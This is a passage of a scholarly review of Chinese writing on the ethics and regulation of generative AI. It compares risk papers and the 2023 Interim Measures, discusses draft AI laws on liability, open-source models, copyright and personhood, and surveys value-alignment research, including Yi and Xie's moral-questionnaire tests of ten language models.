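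Fan Jingbo and Liang Hui (2024), in *Ethical Risks and Challenges of ChatGPT Applications in Education*, match risks and remedies more closely. They divide fairness in education into three stages. At the start, poorer regions lack both access to ChatGPT and the skills to use it well, so Fan and Liang recommend better networks, free or cheap access, and training. While pupils are learning, the program may give them unreliable or biased answers and leak their data. Fan and Liang want it to show how confident it is and give reasons for its answers, and want developers to use more varied training data and anonymize personal details. Cheating affects the results, so they recommend that schools set penalties and teachers check work in progress. A school could check several of these measures. Showing confidence would help only if the figure matched how often the program was right, which the article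 does not discuss.

### Six papers compared

The table below adds four more papers from 2024: *Ethical Interpretation and Exploration of Algorithm Risks under Generative Models*, by Tang Jun and Chen Shan; *Research on Ethical Risks and Responsible Innovation Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technology*, by He Wei, of Henan University; *The Solow Paradox of Ethical Risk in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Lei, Liu and Lan, of a business school in Xi'an; and *The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Chen, Liu and Sun, of Tsinghua University.

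"Main" marks a risk named in a paper's abstract or a heading, and "minor" marks one discussed under another heading. The entries for Meng and colleagues and for Tang and Chen are based on their abstracts.

| Risk | Meng and colleagues | Tang and Chen | He Wei | Lei and colleagues | Fan and Liang | Chen, Liu and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human subjectivity or autonomy | Main | Main | Main | – | – | – |
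| Privacy and data | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Minor |
| Bias | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Minor |
| False information | – | – | Minor | Main | Main | Main |
| Academic dishonesty | Main | – | Main | Minor | Main | Minor |
| Unclear responsibility | – | – | – | Main | Minor | Minor |
| Unequal access or power | – | – | Minor | – | Main | Main |
| Ideology | Main | – | – | – | – | Main |

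The six papers illustrate the range of the form, but they cannot show how often Chinese authors name a risk or whether they wrote about ideology more often after 2022. All six mention privacy and bias, which were already leading concerns in Zhu's review of the years before ChatGPT. None lists the risk that an advanced system escapes human control.

Ideology is a main risk in only two of the six papers, and an author's department does not predict which. Two of the three Tsinghua authors are computer scientists, and the third works in a journalism school. Tang, Li Weixin and Wang Xiaoli all belong to schools of Marxism, yet neither of their abstracts lists ideology among the risks.

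### Two attempts to add a theory

He Wei organises the remedies as a process. The framework, responsible innovation, came into use in fields such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and He Wei takes four steps from a model by a scholar named Owen:

- Anticipation means studying possible harms early, and working out where engineers, officials, users and the public are likely to clash.
- Reflection means that all these groups examine their own conduct. Officials, for example, ask where their measures have fallen short.
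- Deliberation brings the public into a debate among equals about what the technology is for. He Wei adds that government should break up entrenched interests and distribute benefits afresh.
- Feedback means that developers change course in response to what others tell them, while regulators follow each new version. Owen considers this the most important step.

Unlike a fixed list, a process like this can catch risks that nobody had foreseen when the article appeared. He Wei criticises existing national and international principles as hard to put into practice, but the four steps have the same weakness. The article does not say who would call the public debate or what would happen to a company that ignored the outcome.

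The article's treatment of freedom is more unusual. He Wei argues that technology companies can erode freedom by controlling data, and that public authorities can too. He argues that when an agency bases decisions on an algorithm nobody can inspect, people can no longer learn about those decisions, take part in them or supervise them. Zhu had found that Chinese authors rarely used the word "freedom" and seldom discussed systems the government had introduced. He Wei discusses both, though in general terms and without naming a Chinese system.

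Lei and colleagues take their theory from economics. The Solow paradox, named after the American economist Robert Solow, is the observation that companies bought many computers without a matching rise in measured productivity. One common explanation is that a new technology raises productivity only after organisations, skills and rules have adapted to it. Lei and colleagues put this delay at about 40 years for the dynamo, 20 for the steam engine and 10 for information technology. Productivity may even fall before it rises, in a U-shaped curve.

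The authors suggest that a society's ethical level follows the same curve. Soon after a technology appears, some people exploit its flaws and the lack of rules. Police in Shaoxing, for instance, broke up a group that had used ChatGPT to make a video of an industrial fire that never happened. Later, engineers repair the flaws, regulators catch up, the public learns, and the ethical level ends up higher than before. The authors therefore see the present problems as a "normal phenomenon" of an early phase. Their remedies follow the phases, starting with laws and clear liability, then better supervision of platforms and data, and finally infrastructure, skilled people and public education. Many of these remedies follow the government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI.

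Putting the remedies in order is useful, but the curve is only an analogy. The article gives no data, no measure of a society's ethical level and no date for the turning point. It also calls ethical progress an "increasing function" of investment in innovation, which is true of a U-shaped curve only in the long run, because the curve falls first. The mechanism may not apply to ethics. A company that reorganises around a new machine earns more, so it has a reason to adapt, but a fraudster has no such reason to become honest. Recovery would then depend on law and education, as the article's own remedies imply, and not on time passing.

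### Do these papers explain causes?

Tao Tingting and Li Benqian (2024), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, complained in an article on an ethical evaluation index for generative AI that most research describes ethical problems without analysing the technical logic behind them. They therefore went through ChatGPT's training step by step. The preferences of the people who write example answers can enter the model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback can add the biases of those who rank its answers. Text from the internet brings in falsehoods, private details and other people's writing.

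The authors then built an index of 31 indicators and assigned each a technical cause. They set the weights by how often related words occurred in 153 publications. False information received the highest weight, 0.155, followed by information security at 0.123, while value alignment received 0.013. Ideological security is not among the indicators. The weights measure how much attention scholars pay to a risk, and a neglected risk may still be serious. The authors searched mainly international databases, using English keywords, so the index is weak evidence about Chinese writing.

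The complaint is partly right about the six papers in the table. Lei and colleagues trace false answers to errors in the training data, mistakes by the people who label it, and a knowledge cut-off in September 2021. Based on this, they recommend clear labelling rules, training for the labellers and quality checks. He Wei explains how a model can combine scattered, harmless facts into a full portrait of one person, but nothing in the four-step process addresses this problem. Chen, Liu and Sun give the best technical account, including the difference between a program that fills in a missing word and one that predicts the next. Their discussion of risks uses little of it, apart from the point that models absorb bias from data and human feedback. Fan and Liang mention poor data and opaque algorithms only briefly.

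Tang and Chen name three causes. One is that algorithms depend on data that is always limited, and another is that the need for huge amounts of data conflicts with privacy. These two are informative, but the third, that intelligent algorithms erode human autonomy, repeats the problem it should explain. In their abstract, Meng and colleagues make only the general point that technology has two sides.

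Technical causes are not always the important ones. Students cheat partly because of how schools set and mark their work, and people lose jobs because employers decide to replace them. Tao and Li take a good idea too far when they give even unemployment an "algorithmic root". *An Exploration of the Ethical Dilemmas Brought by Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Governance* (2024) looks for causes in the logic of capital and in how people use the technology, as well as in how it is built.

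### What "security" and "stability" mean

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose between them each time. In this literature it has at least five meanings, which require different remedies.

In its most technical sense, anquan means that a program works reliably and does no harm. Chen, Liu and Sun write that OpenAI spent six months improving GPT-4's anquan and reliability after training it, and here "safety" is the natural translation. "Stability" (wending, 稳定) can be just as technical. Lei and colleagues use it for training runs that do not break down and for a dependable cloud service.

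Security can also mean protecting data, whether it belongs to the state or to individuals. He Wei worries about the passwords and bank card details that users type into ChatGPT, and that somebody might endanger the state by collecting secret information from the internet. Zhou Zhibo (2023), in an article on using ChatGPT in China's digital government, distinguishes the risk to the country's "data sovereignty" from the risk to individuals' rights over their own data. Keeping data inside China helps protect data sovereignty, but doesn't limit what a Chinese company may do with its customers' information.

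Public order is another meaning, and the closest to "social stability". Chen, Liu and Sun fear that lost jobs and concentrated power could worsen social conflict, and they recall the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines. The false video of a fire is also a public-order concern. *The Operation Mechanism, Legal Risks and Regulatory Methods of Generative Artificial Intelligence like ChatGPT* (2024) presents regulation as a way to balance innovation with social stability and protect the public's rights. "Stability" can include political control, but a foreign reader who takes it only as a code word for that would miss these concerns about fraud, panic and unemployment.

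Ideological security (yishixingtai anquan, 意识形态安全) means protecting the officially endorsed system of beliefs from rival influence. Chen, Liu and Sun describe two main ways LLMs might threaten it. First, American organisations trained most of the leading models, largely on English text, so the models may pass on biases that were in that text or that somebody added on purpose. Second, foreign governments or "hostile forces" might use models to flood public debate with false and unfavourable statements. As evidence of bias, the authors cite research that found models linking Muslims with violence and making factual and political errors about China.

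The claim about inherited bias can be tested, and it relies on the same mechanism as the familiar worry about sexist or racist output. The article presents the claim about hostile governments as a possibility and gives no example. An "unfavourable" statement can also be true. The article also describes an opportunity for China to use LLMs to monitor foreign opinion and "tell China's stories well" abroad, so its objection is to who uses the technology for persuasion, not to machine persuasion itself.

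Authors in political education go further. *Application, Challenges and Strategies of ChatGPT in Ideological and Political Education in Universities* (2024) warns that the United States and other Western countries may use ChatGPT to spread hostile propaganda among students, and recommends AI products with Chinese intellectual property and a Chinese "discourse system". *Value Tendency, Security Risk and Regulation Path for "ChatGPT + Ideological and Political Education"* (2024) uses "security risks" to mean weaker identification with mainstream beliefs, the loss of subjectivity and a drift in values, rather than hacking. Wang Qianyi (2024) gives a more technical account of how generative AI creates ideological risk, in which the risk comes from data, grows in algorithms and spills out of models. Wang also blames the logic of capital for endless entertainment and "digital colonisation". Wang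 proposes strengthening mainstream values online, but assumes rather than argues that those values deserve protection.

The last meaning is technological independence. Chen, Liu and Sun want China to develop base models comparable to ChatGPT that are "autonomous and controllable" (zizhu kekong, 自主可控). Lei and colleagues want to train specialists who can solve "chokepoint" problems, which involve technologies that other countries could withhold. *A Reshaped World?*, by scholars from Huaqiao University, connects leadership in AI with the power to set standards, raise productivity and control information. These arguments concern a country's position relative to others, and they would still apply if every model were perfectly accurate and fair.

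*Legal Risks and Governance Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that a model's performance depends on the size and quality of its training data, and proposes legally allowing wider use of the copyrighted and personal material in public data. That would help Chinese developers catch up, but it would also give individuals less control over their personal information.

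## 2023 to 2026: legal scholars move from rules for chatbots to a general AI law

While other scholars were still listing risks, the Chinese government imposed legal duties to address some of them. On 10 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The official questions and answers on the Measures cited risks that scholars had also listed, including false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and bias. Zhu had found that Chinese authors leaned towards binding law even before ChatGPT. Legal scholars soon went beyond rules for chatbots and began to draft a general AI law, but they disagreed about who should pay for harm, what data models may be trained on and which systems need close supervision.

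### What the 2023 rules require

The Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a university or company that develops a model without offering it to the public. The April 2023 draft had applied to anyone "developing or using" generative AI products to serve the public, but the final text drops "developing" (Han Kun Law Offices, 2023). Most duties therefore fall on the service provider, a term that includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface.

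- In training, providers must use data and base models from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. For personal information they need consent or another legal basis. They must also take steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.
- For output, providers bear the responsibility of a "producer of online information content", so they cannot present themselves as mere hosts. When they find illegal content they must stop it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter.
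- Towards users, providers must handle complaints, protect what people type in and keep minors from becoming dependent on the service.
- Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors may ask any provider where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

The political clause in Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes harmony, freedom, equality and patriotism. It also bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. Terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography and "false and harmful information" are banned too. Scholars had listed ideological security as one risk among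 many, but the Measures made it a condition of offering the service. The bans are easier to enforce than the values, because the Measures give no test for whether an answer upholds equality or patriotism.

Providers who break the rules face penalties under existing laws. Where those laws set no penalty, providers face warnings, orders to correct the fault and suspension of the service. The Measures do not specify who must compensate someone harmed by a chatbot.

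### Two drafts of a law

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing for the legislature. Two groups of scholars then wrote their own drafts. In August 2023 a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its first version, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The second version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), followed in April 2024. A third came out in March 2025 and extended ethical governance to a technology's whole life cycle, according to Legal Daily (2025).

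The rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), appeared in March 2024. Six law professors and an engineer at a government research institute wrote its 96 articles. Neither draft has official standing. Bit Wise (2024) warned foreign readers in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* that the March text was only an informal expert proposal.

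Zhang and colleagues would put the heaviest duties on "critical AI". The category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size. Developers and providers of these systems would have to assess their risks every year, name a responsible person and prepare an emergency plan. Serious violations could cost a company up to 50 million yuan (about 7 million dollars) or five per cent of its turnover.

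Two months later, a journal at Beihang University published short essays by eight scholars under the title *Artificial Intelligence Law: Necessity and Feasibility* (Yang Jianjun and colleagues, 2024). Six of the eight had helped write the March draft, so the collection overrepresents its supporters, but even they disagreed about the purpose of a law. Yang Jianjun wanted the whole law to address security because AI poses risks to the state, society, companies and individuals. Without naming Yang, Zhao Jingwu objected that risk prevention had become the "general paradigm" of AI law and that scholars often neglected its primary goal of encouraging innovation. Their joint draft accommodates both views by devoting one chapter to promoting the industry and others to controlling it.

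Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, receive the most generous treatment. Zhang and colleagues exclude "free and open-source AI" from the law. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, argues that whoever releases such a model cannot effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an important part of the industry. This explains why the publisher should not answer for every later misuse, but not why it should be free of duties before release, such as testing. Read literally, the exclusion would cover even a foundation model large enough to count as critical, if its developer released it as free and open source.

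Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, presented the competing draft in the same journal. It would reduce or cancel the liability of free, open-source providers only under certain conditions. In *Legal Governance of Open-Source Artificial Intelligence Models*, Zhou (2024) also asks for clear duties to manage the risks of such models. Conditional relief seems the better design because it leaves regulators some influence over the most capable models. Some people in the industry wanted stricter controls. At a Beijing panel in March 2024, which Bit Wise translated, Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said that open models are easier to check and that every released model should in future pass safety certification.

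### Who pays when a chatbot causes harm

If a small company builds a chatbot on another firm's model and the chatbot falsely accuses a doctor of fraud, the Interim Measures require the small company to remove the accusation and correct the model. But the company may have no way to retrain a model it only rents.

Under the draft by Zhang and colleagues, the small company would owe the doctor damages if it had failed in its legal duties. If the chatbot counted as critical AI, the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. The firm that supplied the model would share the liability only if it knew, or should have known, of illegal use and did nothing. If the model was open source, the supplier would not be liable even then. A user who provoked the accusation on purpose would also be liable. The doctor could notify the company, which would then have to act promptly or be jointly liable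 with the user for any further damage.

Cheng Ying, the engineer among the drafters, defends this division. AI now reaches users through a long chain of data suppliers, model builders, app makers and distributors. Cheng thinks lawmakers tend to hold the service provider liable even though it has little control over the model, and that this discourages investment. The draft's remedies include the exemption for open-source models and the rule that lets providers avoid liability by acting on complaints.

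Sun Xiaoxia, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, starts from the task instead of the industry. In *China's AI Legislation: From Preventing Risk to Seeking Fit*, Sun (2026) calls for strict liability and real-time monitoring where life and safety are at stake, as in medicine and driving. Under strict liability, the injured person need not prove fault. Cheng's point about control is a good reason to move liability from app makers to the firms that train models, but a weaker reason to reduce total liability, because a patient injured by a machine needs compensation whoever controlled it. The draft's reversed burden of proof for critical AI lies between the two positions.

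### What models may learn from

The drafters disagreed less over copyright than one might expect. Cheng Ying reports that Chinese developers mostly train on foreign open data sets. Domestic collections grow slowly and draw largely on local government portals and news sites, while copyright keeps out commercial data and CNKI articles. Cheng adds that American courts tend to treat training as fair use and that Japan exempts it from copyright limits. The draft by Zhang and colleagues accordingly lets developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose, does not disturb the work's normal use and does not unreasonably harm its owner. Developers must also mark the source conspicuously.

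The draft's conditions do not settle the hardest question, which is whether training unreasonably harms a novelist if her readers turn to a model that imitates her books. Marking the sources of an answer that draws on millions of documents may also be impossible. Zhou Hui would combine fair use with statutory licensing, under which developers could use works without permission but would normally have to pay, so authors would get some income.

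Scholars disagree more sharply about personal data. Zhou Hui proposes reducing foundation model developers' duties to protect personal information so that they have enough training data. Yang Jianjun points out that training on users' data easily leaks private information, and wants the AI law to stay consistent with the existing law on personal information. Under Zhou's proposal, as with earlier calls to open up public data, individuals would bear the harm, and a model can reproduce a private detail long after training.

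Official technical rules have stayed closer to Yang's position. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the final standard for generative AI. It advises developers to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have explicit permission. The translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete.

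### Can an AI be a legal person?

The philosopher Xu Yingjin had argued that AI has no claim to legal personhood because it lacks imagination. Sun reaches nearly the same conclusion from the law of responsibility. Courts consider both what a person did and whether that person could understand, judge and control the act, which is why the law treats children differently from adults. An AI may perform very well without this kind of understanding, so in most cases the developer, the company that deploys it or the user should answer for what it does.

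But Sun does not rule out a limited form of personhood later, citing the legal standing of companies as a precedent. If AI systems become highly autonomous, lawmakers might create a similar legal form to assign liability and spread risk, without granting the machine any moral status.

Han Xuzhi writes that law can regulate human conduct but not technology itself, so an AI law should govern how people develop, provide and use AI products and services. Han was defining the scope of the law and did not discuss personhood, but on this view an AI has no duties of its own. The draft that Han helped to write likewise defines developers, providers and users as individuals or organisations, and it allows only a natural person, a legal person or another legal entity to hold the copyright in what an AI generates.

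The comparison with companies has a weakness. A company can pay damages because it owns property. An AI with legal personality but no money would protect the people behind it from claims, the opposite of what Sun intends. Compulsory insurance could solve this, but the March draft only encourages insurance, and Sun does not discuss where the money would come from.

### Grades of risk or a list of licences

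In the Beihang essays, Zhang Linghan defends grading AI systems by their importance to the economy and society and by the damage they could do. Regulators would adjust the grades as technology changes, so that most companies would not have the duties meant for critical AI. Zhang sees this flexibility as the way to avoid treating all AI alike.

Zhou Hui sees the same flexibility as a danger, because companies cannot plan and must spend more on compliance if the standards for each grade are unclear. Zhou's group therefore prefers a negative list of activities that would require a licence in advance. For services not on the list, a company with enough users would only have to register, while pure research and small services would not need to register.

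A company would find a list easier to read than a formula, but somebody has to decide what goes on the list, presumably by judging risk. The two systems differ mainly in when officials make that judgement and how often they revise it. Zhang's draft does have the gap Zhou fears, because it gives no figure for the computing power or number of users that would make a foundation model critical.

A law could also sort AI by use, and both camps accept part of this approach. Zheng Zhifeng notes that self-driving cars raise questions about accidents, facial recognition about data, and generative AI about copyright. The March draft has a chapter on nine such cases. Zheng would state the typical problems there and leave the details to later laws for each field.

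### Capability and wisdom

In June 2026 the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* published Sun's objection to basing a law on lists of risks at all. Sun divides the Chinese word for intelligence, zhineng (智能), into its two characters. Neng (能), or capability, means what a system can do, such as recognising, generating or predicting, and how fast it can do it. Zhi (智), or wisdom, means understanding, reasoning, explaining, judging and correcting one's own mistakes.

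According to Sun, many risks come from a mismatch between a system's capability and its wisdom. Current systems often have high capability but low wisdom, meaning that they write fluently and act quickly but their judgement is unreliable. The more human their behaviour looks, the more people overestimate what they understand. The resulting harm is small in a game but serious in a hospital or a court. Sun therefore adds a third element, the task (shi, 事), and argues that the law should assess whether a system's capability and wisdom fit its task.

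Sun would have regulators judge a machine's wisdom by its behaviour, because they cannot observe it directly. A medical system, for instance, should explain its diagnosis and remain accurate with patients from other hospitals. Sun also adapts Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of how people advance from novice to expert. AI would pass through four stages: weak in both capability and wisdom, then strong mainly in capability, then gaining wisdom, and finally combining the two. The law would use different tools at each stage. Sun presents this as an analogy, not an established fact about machines.

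Sun's proposed rules differ by field:

| Field | Examples | What the law should put first |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Courts, education | Human judgement before efficiency |
| Life and safety | Medicine, driving, the military | Capability and wisdom must both meet fixed standards |
| Competing interests | Finance, public administration | Fairness, audits and proper procedure before efficiency |
| Content and efficiency | Media, industry | Efficiency, within limits set by copyright, truthfulness and labour protection |

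The first of two criticisms of risk lists is psychological. Sun thinks people commit the "conjunction fallacy" when they imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, even though several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them alone. Sun is right about the probability, but that is not a reason to reject a list. A law can cover ten risks without assuming that all ten will occur, just as a home insurance policy covers both fire and flood. The chance that at least one listed risk will occur is at least as high as the chance of any single one.

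Sun also says that the European Union's AI Act classifies systems by field of use and effect on rights, and gives too little weight to capability and stage of development. It may therefore burden immature systems too much and highly autonomous ones too little. The best reply comes from Cheng Ying, who two years earlier described the EU's approach as one in which duties grow with risk, and pointed out that the Act also singles out general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Cheng recommended that China draw the line by combining use, technical capability and number of users. A risk-based law can thus take capability into account, and with Zhang Linghan's adjustable grades it can also adapt as a system develops.

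Sun's argument still improves on a plain list because it explains why a model may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. It best explains overconfident diagnoses and fabricated legal cases. It explains less about fraud, mass surveillance or unemployment, where a system may do its task perfectly and still cause harm, though Sun claims only that a considerable share of risks comes from mismatch. The four fields in the table are themselves a classification by use, so a law based on Sun's argument might resemble the European one more than the essay suggests.

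### Alignment and subjectivity as legal terms

Lawyers changed the meaning of the ethical terms they borrowed. The Interim Measures do not mention value alignment, but they require something close to it, since a provider whose model produces illegal content must correct the model through further training. The model must conform to the law and official values, regardless of what a particular user prefers.

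Article 77 of Zhang and colleagues' draft requires developers of general AI to ensure that it is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means", to assess it regularly and to report the results. General AI here means AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many fields, so the article would probably cover today's large language models. It places the duty on the developer, who trains the model, and not on the provider. But the draft does not define value alignment or name the values, so a court could hardly tell whether a developer had done enough. Ma Guoyang (2024), in *On the Basic Principles of AI Law*, uses "value alignment" even more loosely, as a counterweight to accelerationism, the view that technology should advance as fast as possible. Ma argues that a good law balances the two.

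The March draft turned human subjectivity into a set of rights. People seriously affected by an AI decision could demand an explanation, refuse a decision made by AI alone, and have a human take part in a new one. Employers could not dismiss workers on the basis of an algorithm's output. Judges, officials and doctors could use AI only as a reference. Citizens can go to court over such rights, but not over a general appeal to put human beings first.

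A right to refuse does not address part of the philosophers' concern. Wang Xingfu and Zhang Qingxiong feared that people would gladly hand their thinking over to machines, and such people would have no wish to use that right. The rule in the Interim Measures about minors who become dependent on a chatbot comes closest to addressing this fear, but it does not cover adults.

### Where legislation stands in late 2026

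China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, more than three years after the State Council put one on its agenda. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law but gave no date (Caixin, 2026, *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation*). Wang also announced separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. Cheng Ying and Zheng Zhifeng had recommended a similar approach, with a general law that leaves the details to other laws.

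The commission had made a similar promise on 31 July (IT Home, 2026). According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said then that people must lead AI, that AI must serve people, and that its effects on employment need to be dealt with. Scholars have meanwhile continued to write drafts, including one from Zhejiang University that appeared in October.

Narrower laws are moving faster. On 25 August the government submitted to the legislature a revision of the road traffic safety law that includes a safety system for self-driving cars (People's Daily, 2026). Cities and provinces are also writing their own AI rules. *Local Trials in AI Legislation* (2026), in the state magazine Liaowang (瞭望), describes these rules as useful experiments for later regulation of AI safety.

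## 2023 to 2026: value alignment becomes a Chinese research term

The law professors who put value alignment into their 2024 draft did not define it, and researchers in other fields were using the term in several ways. Computer scientists writing in Chinese in 2023 treated it as a technical task. Ethicists, psychologists and management scholars then adapted it to their own questions. Value alignment became common enough that its critics describe it as the dominant approach to AI ethics, including Xia (2025) in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and Sun and Wang in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*.

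### The Chinese words for alignment

The English verb "align" comes from Old French and first meant putting things in a straight line. Information systems researchers used it early on for matching a company's technology to its business strategy, according to Wang Yanfei, Zhang and Zhu (2026), who reviewed the field in *Value Alignment of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence*. The Chinese word duiqi (对齐) also has the literal meaning and is used in word processors for lining up text against a margin.

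Authors use two Chinese terms for "value alignment". Many write jiazhi duiqi, where jiazhi means value or worth. Others write jiazhiguan duiqi (价值观对齐), where jiazhiguan means the values that a person or society holds, as in the official "core socialist values". Wang Yanfei and colleagues complain that the two renderings leave Chinese researchers without a common term. In practice the difference is small, and both are usually translated the same way.

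"Human-machine alignment" (renji duiqi, 人机对齐) refers to the two parties instead of the values. It is the title of the Chinese edition of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, and Yuan and Chen (2024), communication scholars at Tsinghua, combine the terms as "human-machine value alignment" in *Moralizing Technology*. This wording makes it easier to ask whether people should adapt too. Wang Yanfei and colleagues include "people aligning with AI" in their account, by which they mean teaching employees to work with AI and judge its output.

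"Calibration" (jiaozhun, 校准) suggests setting an instrument against a standard. The psychologist Liu Chao used the word in 2023 to argue that human values were the wrong standard. In *On Value Alignment from the View of Trust* (2024), Yan Hongxiu argues that trust based on morality should calibrate value alignment itself.

### Which principles should a model learn?

Yi Xiaoyuan and Xie Xing work at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* in September 2023, a month before its English version. They discuss bias and privacy, as the risk-and-remedy papers do, but also two problems from English-language alignment research, machines that seek power and the difficulty of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

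They first ask which principles a model should follow. Governments and other bodies had by then issued more than 80 sets of AI guidelines, and Yi and Xie compare seven of them, including UNESCO's, the EU's and China's 2021 norms. Only one of the seven, the Asilomar principles, lists value alignment by name. They find three faults in the guidelines:

- Some principles, such as UNESCO's "human dignity", are too vague to tell an engineer what to build.
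- Others, such as robustness, are old research problems and not moral values at all, while care and freedom receive little attention.
- Principles also conflict. A fully transparent system, for example, is easier to attack.

Yi and Xie use normative ethics, the study of which moral rules people should follow, to choose between principles. They adapt Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. In their version, AI may act only on rules that people could want to become universal laws for AI, and it must treat people as ends and never merely as means. Each rule must bind every AI system in every situation, and most people must agree to it. Yi and Xie leave out Kant's idea that moral beings make laws for themselves, because they regard AI as a tool. They also note that the universal-law requirement resembles the Confucian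 saying not to do to others what you would not want done to yourself.

They then turn the test into a formula. For a proposed principle c, they estimate

π(c) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(S₁ | F₁, F₂, aⱼ; Mᵢ) × P(S₂ | F₁, F₂, aⱼ; Mᵢ)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two requirements, Mᵢ is an AI model and aⱼ is one of its tasks. S₁ is a catastrophic collapse, in which AI becomes useless or society suffers disastrous harm, and S₂ is a violation of most people's will. A principle passes if the total is zero or very small. Researchers can also test the opposite of a principle to see how much the principle matters. Honesty should be a rule, for example, because if AI were free to lie, users could not check its answers, models that learned from other models would spread the falsehoods, and people would eventually stop using AI.

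Yi and Xie apply this reasoning to honesty and fairness but do not calculate a value for either. They suggest that simulated societies of AI agents could supply the probabilities. The formula is flawed because it multiplies the two probabilities, so a rule that went against most people's will in every task but never caused a collapse would score zero and pass. Adding the probabilities would avoid this.

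### Ten models answer a moral questionnaire

Yi and Xie wanted to know what values existing models expressed. They used moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others explain moral differences between cultures through five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the theory's questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. The answers range from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant".

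Yi and Xie gave the questionnaire to ten models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, and three Chinese models, GLM-130B, ChatGLM-6B and SparkDesk. They asked each question three times and averaged the scores. When a model refused to answer, they recorded a neutral answer for closed models and the option the model rated most probable for open ones.

- Larger models in the same family tended to score higher. LLaMA-65B beat LLaMA-30B on four of the five foundations.
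- Models with alignment training generally scored higher than those without it. The small ChatGLM-6B did much better than GLM-130B, which tended to give the same answer to every question.
- Newer aligned models strongly favoured care and fairness. On loyalty, authority and sanctity they scored even lower than LLaMA, which had no such training.
- Once a model was capable enough, the method of alignment seemed to matter more than size.

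Yi and Xie attribute the third result to developers training models not to produce abuse, which relates to care, or bias, which relates to fairness. They say developers give less weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity because these vary more between cultures and periods. Yi and Xie do not report a separate moral profile for the Chinese models.

The researchers warn that the questionnaire is short, the answers vary at random and the conclusions may not hold up. They also treat a higher score as better alignment, which is a problem because the questionnaire measures how much someone cares about each moral foundation, and people differ widely in this. A model with a low score for authority may match some people very well, and the chart of results includes no human respondents for comparison. The results are now a historical record of models from 2023. Sociologists later developed other ways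 to measure the values that models express.

### Equilibrium alignment

Yi and Xie complain that researchers often say "alignment" without saying what they are aligning. The different aims of alignment can conflict. For example, a robot told to make a room clean might follow the instruction but defeat the intention behind it by throwing everything out. The people who rate a model's answers, or who write the instructions for the raters, also decide in effect which values it learns. Yi and Xie call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", a phrase from the English-language literature.

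Yi and Xie propose "equilibrium alignment" (pingheng duiqi, 平衡对齐). An aligned model should understand moral ideas, recognise moral problems in real situations and correct its own mistakes, without becoming worse at ordinary tasks. Testing its opinions is not enough, because a model can give the textbook answer to a moral question and then break the rule while writing an essay. Yi and Xie compare this to an old Chinese saying that knowing is easy and doing is hard. They therefore want a second model to evaluate both the first model's answers about morality and its behaviour. The second model would have to handle unfamiliar values and cultures and explain its evaluations.

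The training method borrows the idea of reflective equilibrium from the American philosopher John Rawls. People reach this equilibrium by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. In Yi and Xie's version, developers give the model a few basic principles, and the model also learns how users judge particular cases. Learning from these judgements adapts the model to its setting, while the principles keep it from absorbing users' prejudices.

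Yi and Xie only planned this research and did not build or test such a system. The plan also fits poorly with their Kantian test, because a principle that binds every AI in every situation leaves little room for local judgements to adjust it. Rawls, by contrast, allowed a convincing case to overturn a principle.

### Liu Chao asks whose values should be the standard

Yi and Xie assume that human values are the standard. Liu Chao, of Beijing Normal University, had questioned this assumption in June 2023, before they submitted their paper. Liu (2023) wrote *From "Values Calibration" to "Shared Values Calibration"* for the newspaper Guangming Daily, which published a considerably altered version.

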